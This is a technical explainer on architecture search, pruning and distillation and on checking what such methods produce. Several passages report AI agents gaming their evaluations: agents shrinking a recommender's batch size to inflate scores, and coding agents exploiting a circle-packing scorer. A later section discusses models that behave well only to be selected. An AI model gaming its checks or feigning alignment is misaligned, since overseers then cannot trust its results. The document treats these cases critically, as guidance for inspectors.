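# Inspecting and evaluating neural networks produced by architecture search, pruning and distillation

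## How search, pruning and distillation produce a model

Neural architecture search, pruning and distillation produce neural networks by using an optimisation procedure to make choices that an engineer would otherwise make by hand. Architecture search picks a network's design, including the number, type and width of its layers. Pruning removes parts of a working network. Distillation trains one network to imitate another. Developers use these methods, often in combination, mainly to get models that cost less to run. A derived model is one produced by pruning, distillation or both, and its parent model is the one it came from.

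A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights learned in training, and the results are called activations. Most of the evidence about derived models concerns language models, which read a text and assign a score, called a logit, to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Most language models are transformers. Their attention heads move information between positions in the text, and their feed-forward blocks, or MLPs, process each position separately.

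### Architecture search

*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) splits architecture search into three parts, and a 2023 survey with the same main title keeps the division. The search space is the set of designs that the search may return. The search strategy is the rule for choosing which of those designs to try next. The performance estimate is a quick prediction of how well a candidate would perform after full training.

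In a simple search space, each network is a chain of layers, and the search chooses the number of layers, the type of each layer, and the sizes that go with that type. Many methods search only for small motifs, called cells, and then stack copies of them according to a fixed plan. One well-known space of this kind consists of 40 multiple-choice decisions. People define the search space, and Elsken and colleagues point out that using prior knowledge of what usually works makes the search easier but may also keep it from finding anything new.

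Evolution is the easiest strategy to picture. The program keeps a population of networks, copies one with a small change such as an extra layer, trains the copy, measures its fitness (the score by which the search ranks candidates, for instance accuracy on held-out data) and adds it to the population. Gradient-based strategies put several candidate operations $o_i$ in the same place and compute a weighted mixture of them,

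$$y = \sum_i \alpha_i\, o_i(x), \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

Training adjusts both the network's weights and the mixing weights $\alpha_i$, then keeps the operation with the largest $\alpha_i$. The choice of search strategy has a fairly small effect. In one comparison that Elsken and colleagues report, random search reached about 4% test error on CIFAR-10, a standard image task, while evolution and reinforcement learning both reached about 3.5%.

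Architecture searches estimate how well candidates will perform because fully training each one takes a lot of compute. The 2017 search by Zoph and Le that made the field popular used 800 GPUs for three to four weeks. Later searches train each candidate only briefly, extrapolate from the start of its learning curve, or train one oversized network and score the candidates as sub-networks of it. Because the search chooses a design using only these estimates, a systematic error in them biases the choice.

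In the newest searches, a language model writes the architecture as program code. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes a prototype by Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits a training script, runs it for five minutes, reads the validation score and either keeps the change or reverts it. No one defines a search space beforehand. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a loop of this kind that ran 1,773 experiments. The language model still limits what these searches explore. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026) observes that language models struggle to write valid complex architectures and tend to propose a narrow set of patterns from their training data. This bias replaces the human bias of a hand-designed search space, and it is harder to inspect because no one has written it down.

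*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) combines a language model with conventional evolutionary search. The language model proposes whole networks, each of which gets 30% of its planned training, until the results stop improving. It then divides the best network into slots, each with several interchangeable modules, and the evolutionary search tries out combinations. On one image task, the first phase reached 45.08% error and the slot search reduced it to 38.71%. The slot search gave no improvement on two of the 17 tasks, and the main results rest on a single run per task. The slots are useful to an inspector because they leave a list of the alternatives the search could have chosen, which a freely editing agent does not.

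### Pruning

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, while structured pruning removes whole heads, neurons or layers. After unstructured pruning, the matrices keep their shape, so every component of the parent still has a counterpart, and any gain in speed depends on hardware that can skip zeros. Some NVIDIA chips can do this if exactly two of every four consecutive weights are zero. Structured pruning produces a smaller network, but components that an earlier inspection described may no longer exist.

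Most unstructured pruning of language models uses one of three criteria. In the table, $W_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ of a layer, and $X$ contains the layer's inputs on the calibration data, a sample of text that the method uses to decide which weights matter.

| Method | What it minimises | Calibration data | Surviving weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | $\sum_{\text{removed}} W_{ij}^2$ | none | unchanged |
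| Wanda | $\sum_{\text{removed}} W_{ij}^2\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2^2$ | yes | unchanged |
| SparseGPT | $\lVert WX-(M\odot\widehat{W})X\rVert_2^2$, approximately | yes | adjusted |

Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, regardless of how large their inputs are. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* with a neuron that has two inputs. The first weight is 0.1 and its input is usually around 100, while the second weight is 1 and its input is around 1. Magnitude pruning removes the first weight, so the neuron loses a contribution of 10 to keep a contribution of 1. In large language models, a few activation dimensions are about 100 times larger than the rest. Wanda, their proposed method, therefore scores each weight by $|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$. It compares a weight only with others that feed the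 same output, so it removes the same fraction of weights for every output.

SparseGPT (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) looks for a mask $M$ of zeros and ones, and new values $\widehat{W}$ for the surviving weights, that together keep the layer's output as close as possible to the original. Solving for both at once is intractable at this scale, so the algorithm goes through the matrix column by column, and after each removal it adjusts the weights it has not yet reached to compensate. This works because inputs are correlated. When two inputs rise and fall together, the weight on one can make up for part of the weight removed from the other. Wanda accounts for the size of each input but ignores these correlations. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) shows that the three criteria are successively closer approximations to a single quantity, perturbation energy,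 which is the expected squared change in a layer's output.

The differences between pruning methods are large in practice. Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA 7B without retraining, and mean accuracy over seven tasks fell from 59.99% to 46.94% with magnitude pruning, 54.21% with Wanda and 54.94% with SparseGPT. On the 65-billion-parameter version, Wanda lowered the mean by only 0.3 points. Wanda and SparseGPT were calibrated on the same 128 passages of web text, which is a small sample for deciding which weights to remove. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) improved the reasoning scores of pruned models by up to 50% in relative terms by calibrating on task-specific text. Because the choice of text matters, an inspector should ask for the calibration data early.

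Structured pruning needs a score for whole units, such as layers. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a direct test that removes each candidate layer in turn, measures how much the logits change, deletes the layer with the smallest effect, and repeats. Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026) uses a proxy that takes less compute, the ratio of the size of a layer's output activations to the size of its input activations. Mistral also narrows the network by rotating its activations onto their principal components and keeping the leading ones. Each coordinate in the derived model is then a blend of many coordinates in the parent, so the coordinates of the two models can't be matched one to one.

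### Distillation

Distillation involves a teacher, the model to imitate, and a student, the model that training pushes to imitate it. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its usual form. Their starting point is that a classifier's wrong answers are informative. A picture of a BMW has little chance of passing for a garbage truck, but a far better chance than of passing for a carrot. The bare label "BMW" contains none of this, so the student trains on the teacher's whole probability distribution. To make the small probabilities count, both models divide their logits $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

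$$p_i^{T} = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary softmax function, and higher values flatten the distribution. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between teacher $t$ and student $s$, averaged over the training inputs $x$, as in Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_i p_{t,i}^{T}\,\log\frac{p_{t,i}^{T}}{p_{s,i}^{T}}\Big].$$

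It reaches zero only if student and teacher agree on every input in the data. About other inputs it guarantees nothing.

Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 test errors, and a small one trained on labels without regularisation made 146. The same small network made 74 when it also had to match the large one's softened outputs. They then removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. So a teacher's outputs on some inputs can teach a student about others, and an inspector who knows only the subject matter of the training examples cannot infer what the student has learned.

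Developers of language models use several variants of distillation. A full distribution over a large vocabulary takes a lot of storage, and Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes matching only the teacher's $K$ most probable tokens. In another common variant, the student trains on text generated by the teacher as it would on any other text, without using the teacher's probabilities. This needs no access to the teacher's logits, so a student can have several teachers from different companies. A student that began as a pruned copy of its parent may therefore owe some of its behaviour to models that played no part in training its parent.

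Pruning damages a model, and distillation from the unpruned original repairs it, so the two methods work well together. *Ministral 3* gives a clear account of this process. Mistral pruned its 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1 to 14 billion parameters and trained the result to match the original's outputs. It then pruned that model to 8 billion parameters, distilled again, and repeated the process to reach 3 billion. The 24-billion-parameter model was the teacher throughout this pretraining, so the smallest model got its starting weights from the 8-billion-parameter model but its training targets from the 24-billion-parameter one. When Mistral later trained the models to follow instructions, it used Mistral Medium 3 as the teacher. Each model in the family was trained on 1 to 3 trillion tokens of text, compared with 36 trillion for the comparable Qwen3.

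### Which released models come from these methods

Quite a few models are produced with these methods, according to their developers. Besides the Ministral family and Nemotron Nano 2, *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes a Polish model made by structured pruning and distillation, using an approach similar to NVIDIA's Minitron recipe. The small model in *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) went through two rounds of pruning and distillation, with an intermediate "assistant" teacher about half the size of the original. Liquid AI used architecture search for its LFM2 models and tuned the architecture to the devices they would run on.

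NVIDIA also searches for more efficient versions of existing models. Its Puzzle method, which produced the model in *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026), generates alternatives for each layer, scores them for quality and resource use, and solves an optimisation problem to pick one per layer within limits on memory and speed. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026) applies the method to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. For long texts, the search replaced 8 of the 18 layers that attend to the whole text with layers that attend only to a window of it.

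The most recent case runs all three methods at once. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) reports how NVIDIA cut a 120-billion-parameter vision-language model to 74 billion. The parent is a mixture-of-experts model: 40 of its layers hold 512 small sub-networks (experts) each, of which only a few work on any one token. NVIDIA first ranked the experts by importance on 8 million tokens of calibration data. The search then decided, layer by layer, how many of the top-ranked experts to keep and how wide to make them. It ran a weighted mixture of the candidate sizes, much as in the gradient-based strategy above, and minimised

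$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{budget}},$$

where the first term is the KL divergence from the parent and the second penalises a parameter count more than 5% away from the target. The design settled within 8 billion tokens, at between 240 and 496 experts per layer, and distillation went on until 120 billion.

Compression lowered the mean score on nine benchmarks from 57.58 to 54.74. NVIDIA measured this drop before training the model on text that included the output of two outside models, Kimi-K3 and GLM 5.2. It then applied reinforcement learning and, for the compact version, quantization, which stores weights at lower precision without removing any. The drop is therefore a fair measure of the compression but a poor guide to how the released model performs.

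### Tools for looking inside

Ablation disables a component to measure what depends on it. Haskins and Adams used it to compare how GPT2 and its student DistilGPT2 continue a series of numbers. They replaced a component's activations with an average from scrambled inputs and measured the gap between the logits of the right token and a wrong one. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on a scrambled prompt, copies in one component's activations from a run on the intact prompt, and measures how far this restores the right answer. Roughly, ablation tests whether a component is necessary, and patching tests whether it is sufficient.

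A circuit is the subset of components and connections that carries out a given task. Haskins and Adams found a circuit by ablating heads and MLPs one after another and keeping those whose ablation reduced the logit gap by at least 20%. With only the circuit left intact, GPT2's logit gap shrank by about 19%. Disabling only the circuit reduced the gap from 6.12 to −0.28, so the model slightly preferred the wrong token. Finding a circuit supports a claim about one task, in this case on 100 examples, but provides little information about the rest of the model.

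A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts some piece of information, such as the next number in the series, from the activations at a given layer. Good accuracy on held-out data shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it, which is why Haskins and Adams paired their probes with patching.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get round this. An SAE is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. If $x$ is the activation vector, $z(x)$ the much longer vector of feature values and $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction, training minimises

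$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z(x)\rVert_1\big].$$

The first term rewards accuracy and the second keeps most features at zero. Researchers then label the features by what activates them, or switch them off to see what changes. An SAE fits the activations of the model it was trained on. Training one takes a lot of compute, so it is tempting to keep using the parent's SAE after pruning has shifted those activations.

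### Three separate questions

A model is interpretable if we can understand how it works, evaluable if we can predict from our tests what it will do, and faithful to the objective if it does what its makers wanted. People tend to confuse these properties, but the fact that a model has one is only weak evidence that it has the others.

GPT2 and its distilled student, DistilGPT2, both favour the correct next number in a series, so testing their outputs gives an accurate picture of each. But Haskins and Adams found an early attention head in GPT2 that identifies similar items in the series, and found no equivalent in DistilGPT2. Anyone who applied the explanation of GPT2 to DistilGPT2 would therefore misunderstand how the student works, even if they had tested it well.

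Llama 3.1 8B shows how pruning can affect evaluability. After Wanda removed half the model's weights, von Rad and colleagues measured retention, the derived model's score as a percentage of the parent's, at about 84% on knowledge tests and about 40% on reasoning tests. The pruned model would more or less suit a developer who only needed it to recall facts. But someone who re-ran only the knowledge tests and assumed that its other abilities had held up equally well would greatly overestimate its reasoning.

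Nemotron 3.5 Bolt shows the opposite combination, in which the optimiser did what its loss function specified and the tests revealed the resulting damage. NVIDIA wanted a model that handles images as well as text, but it compressed only the language part, and the distillation loss rewarded agreement with the parent on text. Scores on vision benchmarks fell. To recover them, NVIDIA had to retrain the link between the image encoder and the language model, then train further on vision-heavy data.

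## Checking what an architecture search selected for

An architecture search returns the candidate with the highest fitness, which isn't necessarily a good design. The fitness function may reward the wrong thing, or the candidate may use information it shouldn't have. The search space may be so well chosen that nearly any design in it works, or the winner may have scored highest by chance. An inspector should read the fitness function first, then look for leaks, then compare the winner with random designs from the same space, and finally retrain it and test it on data and at sizes the search never used. The quickest checks come first because reading code takes hours, while retraining can take thousands of GPU hours, and there is little point in retraining a design already found to exploit a leak or a flawed fitness function.

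### Faulty scores in the early searches

When a search scores its candidates as sub-networks of one oversized network, each shared weight has to serve every sub-network that uses it. A candidate's score therefore depends partly on how well it performs with these shared weights, which can differ from how well it would perform with its own. In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2020) compared how candidates ranked with shared weights and when trained separately. They concluded that weight sharing degraded the ranking so much that it no longer reflected true performance, and that the leading search methods did about as well on average as random selection.

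DARTS (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018), the best-known gradient-based search, failed in a different way, by choosing skip connections over convolutions. A skip connection passes its input on unchanged. Gradient-based searches keep the operation with the largest mixing weight $\alpha_i$. Early in training, the convolutions in the mixture are poorly trained and do more damage than a skip connection, so the skip connection's $\alpha_i$ grows. The search then discards the convolutions and returns a network with few weights left to train. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (Zela, Elsken and colleagues, 2020) showed this collapse in several search spaces. In one space, which offered a choice between a convolution and an operation that replaces its input with random noise, DARTS sometimes picked the noise.

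In *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable Neural Architecture Search*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) removed one operation at a time from the trained mixture and measured how much accuracy fell. The operations with the largest $\alpha_i$ were often not the ones the network depended on. An inspector who has the trained mixture can run the same ablation before trusting a selection based on $\alpha_i$.

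### Reading the fitness function

The formula can differ from the description around it. *AutoResearch-RL* defines the reward for its agent as

$$r_t = -\Delta_t + \lambda\,\eta_t, \qquad \Delta_t = \mathrm{bpb}_{t-1} - \mathrm{bpb}_t,$$

where bpb is the validation loss in bits per byte and $\eta_t$ is a bonus for efficiency. Lower loss is better, so $\Delta_t$ is positive when the model improves, and the reward as written goes down. The pseudocode has the opposite sign, so this may only be a slip in the text. The same paper has a bonus for novel edits, $\xi/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the distance from edits already tried. This bonus is largest when the agent repeats itself. The paper is a doubtful source in other ways too (its author list includes "Claude AI" with DeepMind as the employer, although Claude is Anthropic's model), but anyone who read only the prose would have missed both errors.

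ASI-Arch, the search system that Xu and colleagues built, has a more carefully designed fitness function. It looks for better forms of linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the text so far instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. Candidates compete against an existing design called DeltaNet:

$$\text{fitness} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{tests}}) + J\big].$$

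The first two terms are improvements over DeltaNet in loss and test scores, passed through a sigmoid $\sigma$, which flattens out for large values. $J$ comes from a language model that rates performance, complexity, efficiency and novelty on a scale from 1 to 10, with DeltaNet fixed at 5 and Gated DeltaNet, a human-designed improvement on it, at 10.

Performance therefore counts twice in the fitness, once as measured and once as the judge rates it. The top of the judge's scale is an existing human design, so a far better candidate could get no extra credit. Xu and colleagues defend the sigmoid as a way to stop the search over-optimising any one metric. It does limit the reward for doing so, but it also flattens the measured gains of strong candidates, so the judge's score has more influence on their ranking.

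The reward for novelty doesn't seem to have produced much novelty. Another language model classified the ideas in each design as coming from published papers, from the search's own earlier experiments, or from neither, which counted as original. It classified 6.6% of the ideas in the best designs as original, compared with 10.4% in the rest. If its classifications are right, the search mostly selected for new arrangements of standard parts, chiefly gates and convolutions.

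### Looking for leaks

If an architecture lets information from later tokens through, a language model that uses it can copy the next token instead of predicting it. This lowers the model's loss, so a search that ranks architectures by loss will favour that architecture. ASI-Arch has two automatic defences against this.

The simpler defence is a monitor that discards any candidate whose loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, but this catches only large leaks. In the first version of the paper, the small DeltaNet ended training with a loss of 4.575, so the monitor would discard only candidates with a loss below about 4.12. The lowest losses among the published designs were about 4.31, less than 6% below DeltaNet's, so the monitor would have missed a leak large enough to explain that whole gain.

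The causality test is much stronger. It takes a text $x$ and a copy $x'$ that is the same up to position $t$ and different afterwards. A model $f$ that uses only earlier tokens must satisfy

$$f(x)_i = f(x')_i \quad \text{for all } i \le t,$$

apart from rounding error. The test is cheap, since it needs no training, and one clear failure is enough to reject a design. A pass covers only the positions and inputs tried. Linear-attention models usually process text in chunks, so an inspector should place $t$ inside chunks as well as at their edges. It is also worth changing the other texts in the same batch, because a gate that uses batch-wide averages can carry information from one text to another.

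Xu and colleagues also have a language model read each candidate's code for faulty masks (the parts that hide later tokens) and repair any it finds. This may prevent a coding mistake from ruling out a good idea. But the language model can misread code, while the causality test doesn't rely on reading it.

### Searches that exploit their own evaluation

An agent that edits code can raise its score by making the test easier. *RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system whose agents redesign and retrain a production recommender. The recommender learns to pick the right item for a user from those in the same training batch. In one session, the agents cut the batch size from 8,000 to 1,000, which left fewer wrong items to choose from. The scores rose although the recommender had not improved. People spotted the change and reversed it.

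The usual precaution is to freeze the evaluation code, as *AutoResearch-RL* does by letting its agent edit only the training script. That might not have helped Google, because batch size is an ordinary training setting. An inspector needs to know whether the metric depends on anything the agent can edit, and can find out by listing everything the metric uses. The training budget also needs checking. When Pan and colleagues gave each candidate only a few training steps, their agents favoured very high learning rates, up to 3.0, which maximised gains within the short run. The agents weren't cheating, but such short runs select for models that learn fast at the start, whereas the developers wanted models that end up good.

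Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, measured how often agents exploit a score. The agents had to pack 26 circles into a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii, so the results are evidence about agent-run searches in general, not about network design. After each candidate was scored, a second agent read the code and judged whether it solved the problem or exploited the evaluator. When gpt-5.2-codex ran the search, the second agent flagged 7.8% of candidates as exploits in one set-up and 16.6% in another, where the searching agents could also consult a database of past attempts. It flagged none when the smaller gpt-5.1-codex-mini ran the search.

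More capable models may hack more, as Ishibashi and colleagues conclude, but they compared two models, with two runs per condition. Their detector was itself a model, gpt-5.1-codex-mini, and they don't report checking its verdicts against human ones. The percentages therefore show how often the detector flagged hacking, which may differ from how often hacking occurred.

Without the detector, the larger model's best raw scores exceeded $10^{10}$. The true maximum can't be above about 2.88, because the circles' total area can't exceed 1:

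$$\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i \;\le\; \sqrt{26\sum_i r_i^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{26/\pi} \approx 2.88.$$

Ishibashi and colleagues handled these runs by discarding every score above 3 afterwards. The best remaining score was 2.63599, the same as the larger model reached with the detector and no database. With the detector and the database, that model reached only 2.63110. So the detector didn't clearly improve the final result, and it used tokens that could have gone to more candidates. But it can catch a hack with a believable score, such as a fraudulent 2.7, which a cut-off at 3 would let through. Architecture searches need this more than circle packing does, since nobody can prove how low a network's loss can go without cheating. ASI-Arch's 10% threshold is a guess at that limit.

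### Comparing with random search

A search can return an excellent design because its makers chose an excellent search space. To separate the effect of the search method from that of the space, an inspector needs random designs from the same space, trained in the same way. Li and Talwalkar (2019) tried this in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*. They trained an oversized network by activating a random sub-network at each step, used the shared weights to score a sample of random sub-networks, and fully trained the best one. On Penn Treebank, a standard language-modelling test, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 55.5, slightly better than the 55.7 reported for the search method DARTS. On the CIFAR-10 image task, its error rate was about 2.85%, against 2.76% for DARTS.

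Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2020) extended the comparison to eight search methods and five datasets in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*. They reported each method's accuracy relative to the average random design in its own search space,

$$\mathrm{RI} = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{search}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{random}}},$$

and found that many methods struggled to beat that average by a significant margin. Tricks in the final training procedure often mattered more than the design. This is why the comparison has to hold training fixed: a paper that trains its own winner with a better recipe than the baseline's is partly measuring the recipe.

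A random baseline is harder to define for agent-run searches because they have no fixed search space. *AutoResearch-RL* reports a loss of 2.847 bits per byte for the human starting point, and 2.791 for random search and 2.681 for its agent after about 100 experiments each. But the random search only varied settings on a predefined grid, while the agent could rewrite the whole training script, which may explain its advantage. The winner was also selected and scored on the same validation metric.

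Xu and colleagues compare ASI-Arch's winning designs with human designs but report no random baseline. A reasonable substitute would be to have the same language model propose 1,773 designs without seeing any results, and pick the best. About 76% of ASI-Arch's candidates beat DeltaNet on the first round of tests, so either the model's ordinary proposals are already quite good or the first round is easy to pass. Either way, it isn't obvious how much the evolutionary loop adds.

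### How much of a winner's lead is luck

Suppose a search tests $N$ equally good candidates, and each score is the true quality plus normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Noise alone then raises the best score above the true quality by an average of about $1.5\sigma$ for 10 candidates, $2.5\sigma$ for 100 and $3.2\sigma$ for 1,000.

Real candidates do differ in quality. If their true qualities are also normally distributed, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, the best estimate of a candidate's quality $q$ given its score $s$ is

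$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(s-\mu).$$

When the noise is as large as the real differences between candidates, half of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. When the noise is twice as large as those differences, only a fifth of the lead is real.

ASI-Arch's first round was noisy. It tested models of about 20 million parameters on 500 questions per benchmark, and models this small score barely above chance. DeltaNet, for example, got 50.4% on WinoGrande, where every question has two options. A model's average over seven such benchmarks has a sampling error of about 0.8 points, so the best of 1,000 equally good candidates would score roughly 2.6 points too high. The real figure is probably lower because all candidates answer the same questions, which cancels some of the error, although variation between training runs adds to it. For comparison,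 Gated DeltaNet beat DeltaNet by 0.37 points at this size.

The first version of the paper lists its selected designs' scores at 20 million and 340 million parameters. Among these designs, doing well in the small test was no advantage later. About two dozen designs scored at least 38.5 at the small size and averaged about 43.3 at the large one, while some thirty scored 37.0 or less and averaged about 43.5. The comparison is a little unfair to the search because every listed design had already passed a second round of selection, which tends to hide a relationship that exists among all candidates. The search also used the training loss, a steadier measure than the test scores.

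### Retesting the ASI-Arch finalists

A retest removes the luck only if it uses new data and its results cover every finalist, since picking the best of five retests brings some of the luck back.

Of ASI-Arch's 1,773 experiments, 1,350 produced architectures that beat DeltaNet on both loss and test scores. Xu and colleagues trained about 400 of these at a larger size and call 105 of them state of the art. They trained five finalists on 15 billion tokens, up from 1 billion in the first round. On average, the finalists beat DeltaNet by 0.77 points on the development tests, which had guided the search, and by 0.29 points on new tests. Selection on noisy scores would produce a drop like this, though the new tests may simply be harder to improve on.

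Two of the five architectures do worse than DeltaNet on one of the two sets of tests: AdaMultiPathGateNet on the development tests and PathGateFusionNet on the new ones. PathGateFusionNet had the highest average of the five in the first version of the paper.

That version appeared in July 2025 under the title *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. It counted 106 winning designs and reported gains of 1.64 to 1.97 points for the finalists, averaged over eight benchmarks. All eight came from the search's own test suite, so the final comparison tested the designs at a different scale but on benchmarks the search had already used. The revised version is better evidence because it adds new benchmarks.

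The earlier gains also depended heavily on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. DeltaNet scored 52.2% on it, while Gated DeltaNet, another human design called Mamba2, and all five finalists scored between 58% and 61%. Always answering "yes" gets about 62%, so none of these models showed much skill on it. Without BoolQ, PathGateFusionNet's lead over DeltaNet drops from 1.97 points to 1.07.

A baseline score that is low by chance inflates the gains of all five finalists, and averaging the finalists doesn't correct this. The fix is to train the baseline and each finalist several times with different random seeds. Xu and colleagues report one score per model, with no spread over seeds. The revised version includes two short reruns of the search, but these are evidence about whether the loop works repeatedly, not about whether these five designs beat DeltaNet.

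This also weakens the main claim in the current abstract, that the best design's gain over DeltaNet is nearly three times Mamba2's. Both gains are small differences from the same DeltaNet score, so a small error in that score changes the ratio a lot. The ratio was 1.5 with the first version's numbers, and would have been 1.8 if DeltaNet had scored half a point higher.

An inspector should also look at the size and speed of the winners. In the first version, most of the generated designs have 400 to 600 million parameters, while the DeltaNet baseline has 340 million. Xu and colleagues removed designs with excessive parameter counts, but they don't compare the computational efficiency of the ones they kept. The list of winners also has at least one odd entry. SpectralContextMixer had a small-scale loss of 5.151, worse than DeltaNet's 4.575, even though designs had to beat DeltaNet on loss to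 pass the first round. The table marks the difference as an improvement.

The designs are public, so an outside group could settle much of this by retraining six moderately sized models a few times each. Judging by the published numbers, the search probably found designs somewhat better than DeltaNet, but it is much less certain which ones they are.

Pan and colleagues gave Google's recommender a stronger test by running the winning model on live traffic, where user satisfaction rose by 3.77%. The search could not have tuned the model to that measure. The model also improved the main offline ranking score by 19.9%. The largest single gain came from changing the training loss to give more weight to items that people watched for longer, rather than from the architecture. An inspector who looked only at the network's layers would have missed the search's most important change, which was to what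 the model learned to favour.

### Could a search select a model with its own objective?

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) raised a more speculative concern in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Training selects a model by its behaviour on the training data. If the tasks are varied enough, a fixed set of responses does badly, and a model that internally searches for ways to achieve some goal may do better. That goal needn't be the one the developers intended, as long as pursuing it scores well in training. On new inputs the two goals can require different actions, and the model would then competently pursue the wrong one. In the worst case, the model understands the selection process and behaves well so that it is selected, so passing more tests of the same kind would be weak evidence that it has the intended goal.

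Hubinger and colleagues' main example is evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced people who want many other things. The architecture matters to their argument because it determines which algorithms training can reach. They expect models to be more likely to search internally if they can represent complex algorithms and retain information between steps. An architecture search may change both properties without anyone intending it.

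There are good reasons to doubt that this happens in a search like ASI-Arch. Its candidates inherit code but not weights, and each trains from scratch, so later candidates don't inherit a goal that an earlier one learned. At most, a design could pass on a tendency to learn such goals, and the fitness function would have to reward that tendency over fewer than two thousand candidates. These reasons are weaker for searches that share weights between candidates or start from a trained parent, as NVIDIA's Puzzle does.

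In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope disputes the analogy between evolution and training. Evolution selected genomes, which shape how a brain learns but don't contain what it learns, whereas ordinary training adjusts a model's weights directly. This is a good objection to comparing evolution with ordinary training, but a weaker one to comparing it with architecture search, which also selects how a network learns and leaves the weights to a separate process.

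Experiments outside architecture search support parts of the argument. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end anyway. It had kept its skill but pursued the wrong goal. This doesn't show that it searched internally for ways to reach that goal.

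Internal optimisation by itself can be harmless. DeltaNet contains a simple optimiser by design. At each token it updates its memory $S$ by

$$S_t = S_{t-1} - \beta_t\,(S_{t-1}k_t - v_t)\,k_t^{\top},$$

which is one step of gradient descent on $\tfrac12\lVert Sk_t - v_t\rVert^2$, the error in recalling the value $v_t$ from the key $k_t$. Its objective is written in the code and concerns only the accuracy of the memory. The worry is about objectives that training puts into the weights, where nobody can read them off.

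No one seems to have published a case of an architecture search producing a model with this kind of divergent goal. That is weak reassurance, because the training loss and short multiple-choice tests that ASI-Arch used would not reveal one. A direct test would be to train the winning architecture and its baseline on a task like the coin game, with several seeds each, then change the task so that the two goals no longer coincide and count how often models of each architecture pursue the wrong one.

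## Working out how a searched architecture functions

Even if the search was sound and its winner is as good as claimed, an inspector still has to find out what the trained network does. Researchers developed most of the tools for this on ordinary transformers, where every layer has the same parts. A searched architecture may mix several kinds of layer, leave attention out of some layers, or run several operations in parallel and weight their outputs with a learned gate.

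### What the tools take for granted

In a transformer, each layer $\ell$ adds its output to a running total $h$, called the residual stream:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell).$$

All layers read from and write to the same vector, so an inspector can treat $h_\ell$ as an early estimate of the final result. The logit lens applies the model's last normalisation and output matrix directly to $h_\ell$, which gives the tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. These predictions can be misleading, as *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found in GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the logit lens was biased towards some tokens until the very end of the network. The tuned lens corrects this bias by first passing $h_\ell$ through a linear map, trained separately for each layer to match the model's final prediction.

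Both lenses still work if a search deletes a layer's attention, because the layer then simply adds less to the running total. But they need that total, and they suit networks that normalise each layer's input and leave the total itself unnormalised. A search that can move the normalisation, or replace the addition with another operation, may break them. Either change would be visible in the network's code.

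Tools that read attention heads are more fragile, because many current models have few ordinary attention layers. Raschka (2026), in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, describes Solar Open 2, a 250-billion-parameter model with three layers of Kimi Delta Attention, a relative of DeltaNet, for every layer of ordinary attention. A DeltaNet layer has no attention weights to plot, but an inspector can compute a substitute. If the memory starts empty, unrolling DeltaNet's update rule gives the layer's output for a query $q_t$ as

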